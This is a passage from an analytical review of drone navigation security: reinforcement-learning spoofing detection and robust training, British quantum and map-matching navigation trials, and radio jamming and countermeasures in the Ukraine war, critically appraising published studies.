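Panda and Guo report that their own method was almost perfectly accurate and kept both kinds of error low, but they show the results in a bar chart without exact rates. The test was also small, at 20 flights. A detector that made no mistakes in 20 independent flights could plausibly still have a true failure rate as high as 14%.

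The comparison with the signal-based detector is weak evidence about real receivers. The study assumes that the false signals match genuine ones in strength, timing and direction, and that they pass authentication. A detector that looks for differences in the signal can hardly succeed when the simulation has removed them. Humphreys had rated direction checks extremely effective, and the study provides no evidence that a spoofer could defeat them in practice.

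Panda and Guo argue that the gradual shift in position is also consistent with the drone's inertial measurements. This is doubtful for the attack they simulated, because the reported position stays at the false point after reaching it, while the drone's accelerometers and gyroscopes would continue to register manoeuvres. The paper does not describe a test against an inertial sensor, so the simulated attack may be easier to detect by ordinary means than its name suggests.

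A more basic limitation is that the critic calculates its forecast from the same false position as the rest of the software, so it cannot directly detect that the position is wrong. It reacts only if the false position makes the flight look worse. This happened in the simulation because the reported position went to a fixed point and the drone seemed to stop approaching its goal. The critic would have little to react to if a spoofer made the drone appear to progress normally while it flew elsewhere. Panda and Guo did not test such an attack.

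The detector could also raise a false alarm if a headwind, a failing motor or crowded airspace lowered the forecast when nobody was spoofing the drone. The low false-alarm rate is some evidence against this, because the simulation included sensor noise and moving obstacles, but the study did not separately test harmless events that make a flight go badly. An alarm would show that something about the flight had changed, and the drone would need another source of position to find out whether the satellite signals were the cause. Panda and Guo propose to connect the detector to alternative sensors in future work.

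The method's main advantage is that it needs no labelled examples of attacks and little extra equipment on a drone that already has a critic. Developers often discard the critic after training because the drone needs only the policy network to steer. Keeping it would use some computing power but would give the drone a measure of its own progress, which a signal detector does not provide. City University researchers and Dstl explored the related idea of looking for attacks in the explanations of a network's decisions.

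### Training against an opponent

Before working on the detector, the group tried to make the steering itself more resistant. In *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2024) studied attacks meant to bring aircraft into conflict with each other. ("Deconfliction" means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart.) They measured how such attacks affected conventional geometric methods of avoiding collisions, then trained a drone to cope with the attacks.

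The training is a game between two networks. At each step, one proposes the action that it expects to earn the most reward, and its opponent proposes the most harmful one. The drone carries out a mixture:

action = (1 − α) × drone's choice + α × opponent's choice

With α at 0.1, the opponent contributes a tenth of the action. The drone's network learns to maximise the total reward while the opponent learns to minimise it, which gives the objective

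max over θ, min over ω of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where θ and ω are the adjustable numbers in the two networks and E means the expected value. A single pair of networks may settle into a poor compromise, so the method searches for a mixed Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of probability distributions over possible networks, such that neither side can do better by changing only its own distribution.

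The opponent interferes with the drone's actions, whereas a spoofer gives it false information. The hope is that a drone used to being pushed off course will also tolerate a false position. Panda and Guo found that, under spoofing, their method produced more conflict-free flights and fewer conflicts on average than other reinforcement-learning methods.

Training drones to resist false positions probably makes them perform worse in normal flight. When the group later trained drones with α at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the rewards fell and became more variable as α rose. Some of that loss comes from the opponent's interference during training, which would be absent from a real flight. But drones trained this way also tend to fly more cautiously, and may take a longer route even when there is no attack. The training curves do not show how much of the loss comes from each effect.

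This 2024 work received support from the intelligence community fellowship and from *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems: Security* (TAS-S), a project of Lancaster University and Cranfield funded by UK Research and Innovation. It fits the project's subject closely because the aim is an autonomous system that people can still rely on during an attack. The 2025 paper on detection credits only the fellowship.

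### Making the interference gradually stronger

Training against an opponent of fixed strength prepares a drone for interference of roughly that strength. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquia and Guo (2025) instead started with a drone trained at α = 0.1 and made its task harder in stages, this time by interfering with its observations. They trained it with a white-box attack, in which software with access to the inside of the drone's network calculated which small changes to an observation would mislead it most. The researchers raised the maximum size of these changes, ε, from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25.

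A network that adapts to new conditions often loses what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, the method monitors the critic's temporal-difference error:

error = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This compares the forecast at one step with the reward that followed plus the forecast at the next step, where s′ and a′ are the new situation and action. Suppose the critic forecasts −10, the drone then receives a reward of −0.5, and the next forecast is −9. With γ at 0.99, the error is −0.5 − 8.91 + 10 = 0.59, which means the flight is going slightly better than forecast.

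At each stage, the critic learns to keep the distribution of these errors close to that of the stage before, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, this is the average difference between matching entries after both samples are sorted. For example, the invented samples (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5, 1.1) differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the distance is 0.3. Small stages worked best; when the researchers raised ε in steps of 1 or 2, the drone earned lower rewards and became overly cautious.

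The adaptation took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on an ordinary workstation and adds no computing during flight. The researchers then tested the drone against two kinds of spoofing that the adaptation had not included, running 100 simulated flights for each level of air traffic.

In a test where the reported position was wrong by a constant amount, the adapted drone reached its goal within 500 steps in 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best rival robust method. A DDPG drone with no special training did better than several rivals, so training against one kind of interference can evidently make a drone perform worse against another.

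These percentages measure only whether the drone arrived, so a flight could count as a success even if the drone came dangerously close to another aircraft. A separate comparison with eight moving obstacles counted conflicts, and the adapted drones had fewer than the drone they were adapted from. However, this comparison used spoofed flights, and the researchers apparently used it to choose which stage of the training to keep, so the choice of the final drone depended partly on its performance under spoofing. This probably had little effect on the results, because the stages they compared had similar averages.

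In the other test, the false position changed during the flight to make nearby obstacles seem farther away. Most drones still reached their destination, so the success rate did not distinguish between them. The adapted drone needed up to 22% fewer steps, at the median, than the best robust rival. It also had the smallest difference between how close it appeared to come to obstacles and how close it really came. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it represented the danger more accurately. But the simulated attack acted only near obstacles, so a drone that stayed farther away from them would also show a smaller difference.

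The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. If an unfamiliar attack produces forecast errors similar to those in the last stage of training, the drone's expected reward should stay within a calculable range. The proof has a gap. For a function T that cannot change faster than a fixed rate L, the standard result is

W(T(μ), T(ν)) ≤ L × W(μ, ν)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. So similar situations produce similar errors. The proof uses the reverse, and infers that situations must be similar because their errors are. Two very different situations can produce the same errors, so this step does not follow. The case for the method therefore rests on the simulations.

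This matters for normal flights because Panda and colleagues rely on the guarantee to argue that added resistance can reduce performance only by a limited amount. They compare the finished drones only under attack, so they do not show how much longer an adapted drone takes, or how many more conflicts it has, when its position is correct. They also say they still need to repeat the training from independent starting points, which would show whether the large advantage over other methods depends on one lucky run.

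### Switching between policies

No single level of caution suits every attack. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a drone that carries five policies, an ordinary one and four trained against opponents with α from 0.1 to 0.4. Software chooses among them during flight. The policy with α at 0.2 performed best against one fairly weak level of interference, while the one with α at 0.3 performed best against stronger interference.

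The objective is to select the policy whose value estimates change least under attack. But a drone with a false position has no true observation to compare it with. The software therefore creates its own misleading observations and calculates d, the Wasserstein distance between the ordinary critic's estimates without interference and each policy's estimates with it. It then gives each policy a score:

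score = c × smallest d / this policy's d

where c is a constant below 1. If c is 0.9 and two policies have distances of 2 and 4, their scores are 0.9 and 0.45.

The software treats each score as a probability of success and estimates it by trial, using discounted Thompson sampling. It keeps a tally of successes and failures for each policy. At each step, it draws a random number for each policy from a distribution based on that tally, and uses the policy with the highest number. It usually chooses policies with good records, but the numbers for policies with few trials vary more, so it sometimes chooses those too. Older results gradually lose weight, so the choice can change when the interference does. With a discount of 0.8 per step, a result keeps about 11% of its original weight after ten steps.

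Panda and Guo tested the system over 100 flights for each kind of attack. Against white-box interference with its observations, it improved the average reward by 50%. It had about 5% more flights without conflicts than a drone trained on misleading observations, and about 10% more than one trained against an opponent that sometimes took over its actions. The drone trained on misleading observations avoided conflicts more consistently but earned lower rewards. Under spoofing, the switching system also earned higher rewards than the other systems, but the paper shows this result only in a chart.

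Panda and Guo call the system "antifragile", meaning that it gets better as attacks get stronger. Their flight tests support only the weaker conclusion that it performs better than other systems under the same attack. To show that the system benefits from being attacked, they would also need results from flights without an attack, which they do not report.

Those results would also show how much switching harms performance in ordinary conditions. The system could in principle avoid most of the loss by using its ordinary policy whenever nobody is interfering. But the scores come from interference that the software generates, so they may favour a cautious policy even when the drone is receiving its correct position. The simulator also left out sensor noise, delays in the controls, lost messages and weather. Panda and Guo plan to add these and to test the system on physical drones.

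## British trials of navigation without satellites

A drone that loses its satellite signals, or detects that they are false, needs another way to find its position. Its inertial sensors help only briefly, because a constant accelerometer error *a* causes a position error of ½*at*² after a time *t*. To stay within 30 metres for ten minutes, the accelerometer error would have to be below 17 millionths of gravity.

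Gyroscope errors make the position error grow even faster. The flight computer uses the gyroscopes to keep track of which way is down, so that it can subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings. A constant gyroscope error ω tilts the calculated vertical further every second. Part of gravity then looks like sideways acceleration, and the position error after time t is roughly gωt³/6. With a gyroscope error of 10 degrees an hour, this comes to 17 metres after one minute and 17 kilometres after ten.

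Even the navigation-grade inertial systems on large aircraft drift by a few kilometres an hour, according to *Inertial quantum sensors using light and matter* (2016). Software can slow the drift of cheaper ones. Flare Bright, a small company near Oxford, models how a particular drone flies and uses data such as motor speed to correct the inertial estimate of its position. The government funded the early work, according to DASA's *Flare Bright continues to fly high* (2023). Calibre Defence's *Flarebright unveils Tactera, strike grade GNSS free navigation* reports that the corrected estimate can still drift by up to 3.5 kilometres in 30 minutes.

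### What atomic clocks and cold atoms contribute

Most of the British trials have tested atomic clocks or sensors that use cold atoms. An atomic clock steadies an oscillator by comparing it with a natural frequency of atoms. When satellite signals vanish, it can keep radios and networked sensors in step. It can also help detect false time signals. If a satellite receiver calculates a sudden change in the error of a clock known to be steady, the signals are suspect. But this check would miss a spoofer who falsifies the position and leaves the time correct.

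A clock can help determine a position only by timing a signal from a known place.

A cold-atom sensor measures motion. Lasers slow a cloud of atoms, usually rubidium, until it is close to absolute zero, and then release it. Three laser pulses split the atoms' matter waves, redirect them and recombine them. The waves interfere, and the result depends on how the sensor has accelerated relative to the freely falling atoms:

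phase shift = k × a × T²

Here a is the acceleration, T is the time between pulses and k depends on the laser's wavelength. For rubidium, k is about 16 million per metre. If T is 10 milliseconds, an acceleration of 0.001 metres per second squared shifts the phase by 1.6 radians, about a quarter of a cycle. Doubling T makes the sensor four times as sensitive, but the atoms also fall four times as far, so the sensor needs more room.

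Because k and T hardly change with age or temperature, the readings drift much less than those of a mechanical accelerometer. But the phase repeats, so in this example accelerations that differ by 0.004 metres per second squared give the same phase, and an aircraft's vibration is far larger than that. Engineers therefore add a mechanical accelerometer to follow the rapid motion and use the atoms to correct its slow drift. In *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying*, Everitt, White and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced long-term drift about 70-fold in a 56-hour test on a stationary sensor. They work for Q-CTRL, an Australian company that makes such sensors.

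### The trials from 2024 to 2026

The first British flights took place at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire and ended on 9 May 2024. Infleqtion, a quantum technology company, worked with BAE Systems and QinetiQ to fly two devices on an RJ100, a converted airliner. UKRI's *Un-jammable quantum tech takes flight to boost UK’s resilience* describes them as an optical atomic clock called Tiqker and a system for holding ultracold atoms. The atom system was the core of a future inertial sensor, so the flights could show that the equipment worked in the air but not that it could navigate. The partners published no figures for timing, acceleration or position.

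UKRI, the public research funder that contributed nearly £8 million, called these flights the first of their kind in the world to be publicly acknowledged. That is true only if the claim is read narrowly, because *Inertial quantum sensors using light and matter* had already described a cold-atom sensor operating on an Airbus.

In 2025 the Southampton company Aquark Technologies ran its AQlock, a cold-atom clock, on a Royal Navy patrol boat in the Solent to test its stability at sea. The Royal Navy first identified the boat as HMS Puncher, but later named HMS Pursuer and said the test lasted three days (Royal Navy, 2026). The clock ran without stopping, but the Navy did not give its timing error in either announcement.

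That October, the Royal Navy (2025) reported a trial of Tiqker on XV Excalibur, an uncrewed submarine. A submerged vessel cannot receive GPS, so it has to keep its own time until it surfaces. Infleqtion's *Precision Timing* states that Tiqker has outperformed caesium clocks for more than a day without outside correction, but gives no separate result from the submarine.

The Royal Navy (2025) announced in December that Imperial College London had tested, aboard the cargo ship MV Anvil Point in the Arctic, a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. Imperial showed its first prototype in 2018 and took a later version to sea in 2023. Joseph Cotter, the project's lead scientist, said the Arctic trial would help the team work out how to make the sensor resistant to shock. Imperial has not published the sensor's accuracy at sea.

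The University of Strathclyde and the company CPI TMD tested a cold-atom accelerometer alongside conventional sensors on THV Galatea, a ship that maintains buoys and lighthouses. This was the first field trial of their method of trapping atoms, according to the university's *Quantum navigation system successfully tested at sea*. CPI TMD reported "stable performance" but gave no figures. The partners planned a second trial for the end of 2026.

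In February 2026, Dstl's *Trial speeds up next generation of atomic clocks* reported a test in which manufacturers left clocks and components running unattended for long periods. Dstl did not say how many kept working or how well they kept time. It plans a broader trial in 2027. The goal is for Britain to deploy quantum navigation, including atomic clocks, on an aircraft by 2030, and an installation on a large aircraft would meet it.

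The trial on Portsdown Hill, near Portsmouth, came closest to a test under attack. In August 2026 the Royal Navy reported that two AQlocks at separate sites had supplied timing to a Giraffe 1X radar, made by Saab. Radars that share what they detect need matching clocks. If one timestamp is wrong by a tenth of a second, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second appears 25 metres out of place. The team simulated spoofing and jamming, and the radar's operators could see the effects, including timestamps the team had deliberately misaligned. The Navy did not say how small an error the operators could notice, or how well the radar worked during the interference. The team tested protection against false time and did not use the clocks to find a position.

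### Whether these systems are impossible to jam or spoof

UKRI said the systems on the RJ100 "cannot be jammed or spoofed by hostile actors". This is correct for radio interference, because a clock or cold-atom sensor does not need to receive a signal, but a complete navigation system can still go wrong.

Duncan and Green explain in *Imperial-built quantum sensor travels to the Arctic for GPS-free navigation* that an inertial system calculates its position from a known starting point. If that starting point, or a correction accepted during the journey, comes from a false satellite signal, every position calculated from it will be wrong. The added mechanical accelerometer also remains vulnerable to physical interference.

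An inertial system that drifts more slowly still accumulates error. Everitt and colleagues provide the kind of measurement that the British trials lack. After an 83-kilometre voyage lasting six hours, a good conventional inertial system's position estimate was wrong by 26 kilometres. The researchers reduced this error to about 4 kilometres by measuring gravity with cold atoms and matching the readings to a map. For the first 70 kilometres, the error stayed at about one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres). That could help a ship in open water, but a drone looking for a railway bridge needs far better accuracy.

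Size is the other obstacle. Henry White of BAE Systems, who worked on the RJ100 flights, expected ships to use the technology first because they have more room. In the BBC's *Unjammable navigation tech gets first airborne test*, he predicted that it could shrink to the size of a shoebox in five to ten years. He described it as a back-up to GPS. Ken Munro, a security specialist outside the project, expected it to take 10 to 20 years to reach practical use in British commercial aviation.

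### Quantum equipment on small drones

British researchers have flown cold atoms on small drones, but not a working cold-atom navigation sensor. On 7 March 2017, a team from Birmingham and Strathclyde flew a magneto-optical trap, which cools and holds the atoms, above a field in Birmingham. Earl, Vovrosh and colleagues (2022) report in *Demonstration of a Compact Magneto-Optical Trap on an Unstaffed Aerial Vehicle* that the drone hovered at about 10 metres for ten minutes while the trap produced several clouds of atoms.

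The trap weighed 6.56 kilograms and used 80 watts. The drone itself needed at least 3,000 watts, so the extra power hardly mattered, but the team estimated that the payload cut the maximum flight time from 32 minutes to 18. A complete sensor would also need the laser pulses and some protection against vibration. Earl and colleagues calculated that an existing cold-atom gravity instrument would have to be about 50 times lighter to match the trap's weight.

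In 2023 Aquark and the missile manufacturer MBDA flew a cold-atom trap on a quadcopter. The Quantum Insider's *Aquark Technologies Demonstrates Airborne Cold Atom System on a Small Drone* reports that the system weighed less than 10 kilograms and trapped atoms continuously in the air, rather than in short bursts. Aquark reported no measurement of acceleration or position.

The Lumberjack, a 36-kilogram American drone, has flown with a different kind of quantum sensor, a magnetometer that used the Earth's magnetic field to find the drone's position (Szondy, 2026, *Quantum compass takes flight on Northrop’s Lumberjack drone*). Seapower Magazine's *Northrop Grumman’s Lumberjack Proves Quantum-Enabled Flight Capabilities* (2026), a company press release, calls the system "jam-proof" but gives no accuracy figure.

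### Matching camera images to maps

Small drones can already carry lighter alternatives, and the war in Ukraine has created strong demand for them. The simplest is visual odometry, in which software tracks points on the ground from one camera frame to the next and calculates how far the drone has moved. According to *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues, 2026), the error grows by about 1% of the distance flown, which is about 50 metres after 5 kilometres.

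Matching the camera's view to a stored satellite image stops the error from accumulating. Sharma (2026), in *NGPS*, describes a system that does this once or twice a second:

1. It selects a part of the satellite image, about 90 metres across, around the place where it expects the drone to be.
2. Neural networks pick out distinctive points in both images and pair them up.
3. It discards pairs that do not fit the rest, and works out how the camera's view lies on the map.
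4. It sends the resulting position to the navigation filter, with a confidence score γ between 0.1 and 0.8.

The filter assigns the position a variance of 1/γ² square metres, so a poor match has little effect. For example, if the prediction has a variance of 4 square metres, the filter moves 72% of the way towards a position with the highest score but only 4% towards one with the lowest.

Sharma tested the system on a six-rotor drone and compared it with visual odometry alone:

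| Ground below | Height, metres | Successful matches, % | Typical error with matching, metres | Typical error without it, metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City rooftops | 100 | 92.4 | 1.82 | 8.14 |
| Suburb | 80 | 90.8 | 1.94 | 9.67 |
| Farmland | 60 | 83.6 | 2.73 | 15.32 |
| Mixed | 100 | 89.7 | 2.06 | 8.89 |
| City and mixed | 150 | 78.3 | 6.04 | 11.23 |

Farmland was difficult because one part of a field looks much like another. At 150 metres, the ground showed less usable detail. The method also works badly if the satellite image is out of date, and darkness, fog or open water can make it fail. The flights were slow, lasted 6 to 12 minutes and involved no spoofing. If false signals had already shifted the estimated position far from the true one, the system could search the wrong part of the map.

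Train García and colleagues, who work mainly for a Spanish autopilot company, tested a 10-kilogram drone during real jamming and spoofing at Jammertest in 2025. It detected the false signals, stopped using them and kept to its route by comparing the ground with stored images. A drone first has to collect these images by flying over the area with a reliable position. The attack was also easy to recognise, since the false signals gave a fixed position while the drone was flying at 15 metres per second or more. A false position that drifted slowly would have been a harder test.

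A back-up also fails if the drone cannot switch between navigation sources. On 11 December 2025, a British company tested a fixed-wing drone with a new visual navigation module on Salisbury Plain. The module handled both visual navigation and the switch to other sources, such as GPS, so a single fault disabled both. The drone crossed the boundary of its permitted area and the operator deliberately brought it down, according to *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The company has since put fallback logic in the flight control system and added a clearer warning for the pilot.

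### Matching the shape of the ground

Terrain matching can work in the dark. The drone measures its height above the ground with lidar or a radar altimeter and subtracts this from its altitude to get the ground's elevation. After several measurements it has a profile, which it compares with a stored elevation map.

Suppose that the map gives heights of 50, 52, 57, 61, 58, 54 and 53 metres at points 30 metres apart, and that the drone measures 56, 61 and 59 metres at three successive points. The software can try each possible starting point and add up the squared differences:

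| Starting point, metres along the route | Heights on the map, metres | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 52, 57 | 121 |
| 30 | 52, 57, 61 | 36 |
| 60 | 57, 61, 58 | 2 |
| 90 | 61, 58, 54 | 59 |
| 120 | 58, 54, 53 | 89 |

The drone most likely started the profile at 60 metres. Over level ground, every starting point would fit equally well.

Flare Bright's version, Tactera, uses a 170-gram lidar sensor that costs about £500. The company told Calibre Defence that Tactera had been accurate to about 30 metres in flight tests in Spain. At a demonstration in Bedfordshire in March 2025, three drones flew by GPS while Tactera calculated their positions in the background without steering them. By sharing data, the drones could all benefit from one good terrain match, which Flare Bright said could bring the error below 10 metres, although a wrong match could presumably spread in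 the same way.

Kelvin Hamilton, the company's chief executive, called Tactera "unjammable and unspoofable" in an interview for *UK's Flare Bright plans to improve accuracy of Tactera before year end* (Rozouvan, 2025). Radio jamming does not affect the lidar, but somebody could try to deceive it with false light. The swarm version can also use GPS occasionally to reset its position, so a spoofed GPS signal would give it a false position unless the software checked it first.

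Train García and colleagues used terrain matching and visual odometry on recorded flight data, and report an average error of 239 metres over a 187-kilometre route. That accuracy would be enough to find a town but not a bridge. Very low flight is also difficult. In a German competition for drones flying below 25 metres, only one team managed flights of a kilometre or more in adverse conditions, according to its paper, *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025). The team matched slopes measured by lidar to stored terrain data.

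### Matching the magnetic field

Magnetic navigation works over water and in cloud. Rocks in the Earth's crust slightly strengthen or weaken the magnetic field, and a drone can find its position by comparing these variations with a map. These variations are typically 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, in a total field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla.

The best published results come from Q-CTRL's flights in a Cessna over Australia in February 2025. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a final error of 22 metres on the best flight. Across the flights, the error was at least 11 times smaller than a high-grade inertial system's. Each magnetometer head weighed about 70 grams, and the team estimated that a minimal set of magnetic sensors and electronics would take up 4.2 litres.

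The main difficulty with magnetic navigation is the aircraft's own magnetism, which can be 100 to 1,000 times stronger than the mapped variations in the Earth's field. Q-CTRL's software learns to subtract this interference during the flight. Poor maps also limit accuracy, and solar storms can disturb the Earth's field by thousands of nanotesla.

The University of Sussex tested a quantum magnetometer on a naval survey vessel from Portsmouth in the summer of 2025. The Royal Navy (2025) said it had mapped magnetic features around the vessel but did not publish a position error.

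### Jam-resistant antennas

A jam-resistant antenna lets a drone keep using satellite navigation despite jamming. It consists of several small antennas, and a jamming signal reaches them at slightly different times. For two antennas a distance d apart, the difference is d sin θ / c, where θ is the angle of arrival and c is the speed of light. The receiver delays one copy of the signal by that amount and subtracts it from the other, which cancels the jamming but largely preserves signals from other directions. A simple array of N antennas can cancel interference from at most N − 1 directions.

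The drone then keeps the usual accuracy of GPS if enough signals remain. The method fails if there are too many jammers, or if a jammer is in nearly the same direction as the satellites the drone needs. For GPS, the antennas also usually have to be about 10 centimetres apart, which takes up a lot of space on a small drone.

The British company Helix Geospace supplied an antenna system for a project with the drone manufacturer Windracers and the universities of Bristol and Sheffield. The project concerned drones weighing up to 450 kilograms at take-off. According to Shephard Media, Helix said the system would detect jamming and spoofing, locate the source and remove the effect. Helix's announcement did not include test results.

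## Radio jamming in Ukraine and the British response

A drone that can navigate without satellites usually still needs a radio link to receive commands and send video. The war in Ukraine has tested these links far more severely than any trial. Much of the public evidence comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London whose researchers regularly visit Ukrainian units.

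### Losses and failures since 2022

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, 2022) uses data from the Ukrainian General Staff to study the fighting from February to July 2022. Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used in that period. Quadcopters lasted around three flights on average, and fixed-wing drones around six. The risk on any one flight was therefore much lower than 90%. If it was the same every time, about one in three quadcopter flights and one in six fixed-wing flights ended in a loss.

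Many of the drones that survived brought back nothing useful. Zabrodskyi estimates that only about a third of missions succeeded. Some drones found no target at the expected location. More often, Russian forces disrupted the drone's control link or navigation, or dazzled its sensors. Crews could improve a drone's chances by programming its route in advance and keeping its transmitter off, but then they could not see the pictures until it landed, and by then the target might have moved. The loss figures do not separate jamming from gunfire and missiles, so they measure how dangerous the front was for drones in general.

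In its next estimate, in May 2023, RUSI put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month. According to The Week (2023), RUSI's researchers had interviewed and observed Ukrainian units that April and May and consulted officers who collected data on the fighting. They found roughly one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. The monthly total depends on how many drones Ukraine was flying, so it does not show whether each flight had become riskier since 2022.

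Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine's drone use then grew from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with RUSI's estimate that Ukraine was already losing 10,000 a month in 2023, though the two counts may cover different kinds of drone. The number of drones used is also a poor measure of how many failed. Many were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target, so even a successful attack uses one up.

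About a tenth of the long-range drones Ukraine sends against well-defended sites reach them, according to a RUSI study based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) reports from the same study that 100 to 150 drones are launched for ten to get through, or 7–10%. This rate reflects Russian air defence as a whole, including missiles and guns, and applies only to sites that Russia has chosen to protect. Ukraine has become better at finding others.

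The evidence from 2026 is mostly about tactics. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes the Rubicon Centre, a Russian drone unit that hunts Ukrainian drone crews, radars and jammers. When Ukraine moves its jammers back from the front to protect them, they have less effect on Russian drones. The paper cites a press report that Rubicon destroyed 70% of the drone units in a Ukrainian brigade. That figure covers only one brigade, and much of the paper's data on Russian strikes comes from a pro-Russian website.

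These later figures show that both sides have kept using drones in growing numbers despite heavy losses. None of them repeats the 2022 measurement, so they do not show whether a typical flight is now more or less likely to fail because of jamming.

### Jamming as a contest of received power

Whether jamming cuts a link depends on how strongly the noise and the operator's signal reach the receiver. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is

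J/S = (Eⱼ / Eₒ) × (dₒ / dⱼ)²

Here Eⱼ and Eₒ are the power that the jammer and the operator direct towards the drone, and dⱼ and dₒ are their distances from it.

If the operator and the jammer have the same transmitter and antenna, but the operator is 5 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 1 kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 5², or 25, times as strong as the signal. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a factor of 25 is about 14 dB.

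Spreading the signal over a wider band of frequencies can make up for this. The receiver uses the spreading code to put the signal back together, but the noise stays spread out. If this makes the signal 100 times stronger relative to the noise, a gain of 20 dB, the signal ends up four times as strong as the noise, which gives the link a margin of 6 dB.

The margin shrinks as the drone approaches the jammer. In this table the operator stays 5 kilometres from the drone:

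| Distance to jammer, km | Noise relative to signal, dB | Margin after 20 dB of gain, dB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 34 | −14 |

A vehicle that carries its own jammer is hardest to attack in the last few hundred metres of a drone's approach, when the pilot most needs to see it.

The gain is roughly the bandwidth divided by the link's data rate. If video had 50 times the data rate of the commands in the same band, the gain would fall from 100 (20 dB) to 2 (3 dB). The video also travels from the drone to the operator, so the relevant distance is between the jammer and the operator's receiver.

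The example shows why distance matters so much, but it cannot predict the range at which a real link will fail because it leaves out many other factors. A jammer on a vehicle may be much more powerful than a pilot's controller, and either side may use an antenna that concentrates its power in one direction. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth weaken signals. A drone diving towards its target may lose its line of sight to the operator while the jammer still has a clear path. Receivers also need some margin to work reliably, and how much depends on their design.

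It also assumes that the jammer can transmit freely, which is seldom true near the front. Watling and Bronk (2024) point out in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* that an enemy can locate a jammer from its transmissions and attack it. Continuous jamming therefore requires several jammers in different places that take turns transmitting.

Jamming disrupts friendly equipment too. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian forces had to coordinate jamming down to platoon level, because the jammers on a few vehicles could interfere with those vehicles' own radios. Heavy jamming protects troops during an assault but makes it hard for their own side to fly FPV drones. Watling's evidence dates from August 2025 or earlier, and much of it comes from units he chose because they had been unusually successful.

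### Frequency hopping

To jam a link that hops between channels, a jammer must either spread its power over all of them, so that each of 100 channels receives only a hundredth, or try to detect each hop and follow it.

Early FPV drones mostly used analogue video on a fixed channel. One of Molloy's interviewees explained that anyone with a portable receiver could watch the picture and work out what the drone was about to attack. Between 2024 and 2026, manufacturers moved towards digital links with frequency hopping, which are harder to intercept and jam. They also began to use a much wider range of frequencies. Ukraine and Russia then needed more jammers to cover them all, and Molloy found that coverage along the front still had gaps.

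In an operation near Pokrovsk in 2024, Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators whose aircraft used a frequency that Ukrainian equipment could not counter. Several villages had fallen by the time the Ukrainians adapted, according to a soldier cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans. Russia's advantage came from surprise and was temporary.

In a laboratory in Ukraine, Watling and Bronk examined the more elaborate radio link of the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles in search of a target and then dives into it. The drone receives its messages on two hopping frequencies and compares them. If the messages differ, it uses a third frequency to determine which is genuine. Watling and Bronk concluded that only a very capable jammer could reliably defeat a link that hops quickly enough.

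Such jammers exist, and Donaldson's *Security of UAV data links* counts both jammers that follow the hops and powerful ones that cover the whole band as serious threats. Frequency hopping also makes the drone's radio more complicated and expensive. Some pilots don't want to give up analogue video, because flying an FPV drone requires a picture with almost no delay. Watling found that Ukrainian operators still generally preferred analogue video to automatic guidance in 2025.

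### Directional antennas

An antenna that concentrates power towards the drone strengthens the operator's signal without a more powerful transmitter. Making the signal ten times as strong adds 10 dB to the margin. A directional antenna on the drone can also help by receiving less from the jammer's direction than from the operator's.

A Ukrainian drone operator told Molloy that changes to antennas and signal boosters had increased a commercial quadcopter's range from 3 kilometres to 15, but only with luck and no electronic warfare. This is good evidence that the changes extend range when there is no jamming, but weak evidence that they help a drone resist it. Watling and Bronk tested Russian multi-element antennas, which protect satellite reception, and judged that defeating an eight-element version took specialised equipment and operators.

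The antenna has to point in the right direction, which is difficult on a small drone that keeps turning. It works least well when the jammer is in nearly the same direction as the operator. The enemy can also search for the transmissions of a high-power drone antenna on the ground. Rubicon does this, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans think this is probably how it finds well-camouflaged crews.

### Fibre-optic cable

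A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre about as thin as a hair, which unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel along the fibre as light, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot keeps a clear picture right up to the target, even when the target carries a jammer.

Russia has adopted these drones on a large scale. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites Ukrainian military reports from January and February 2026 that Russian forces were leaving fibre-optic drones on the ground beside supply routes and activating them when a vehicle approached. A jammer on the vehicle could cut the link to a radio-controlled drone in the same place.

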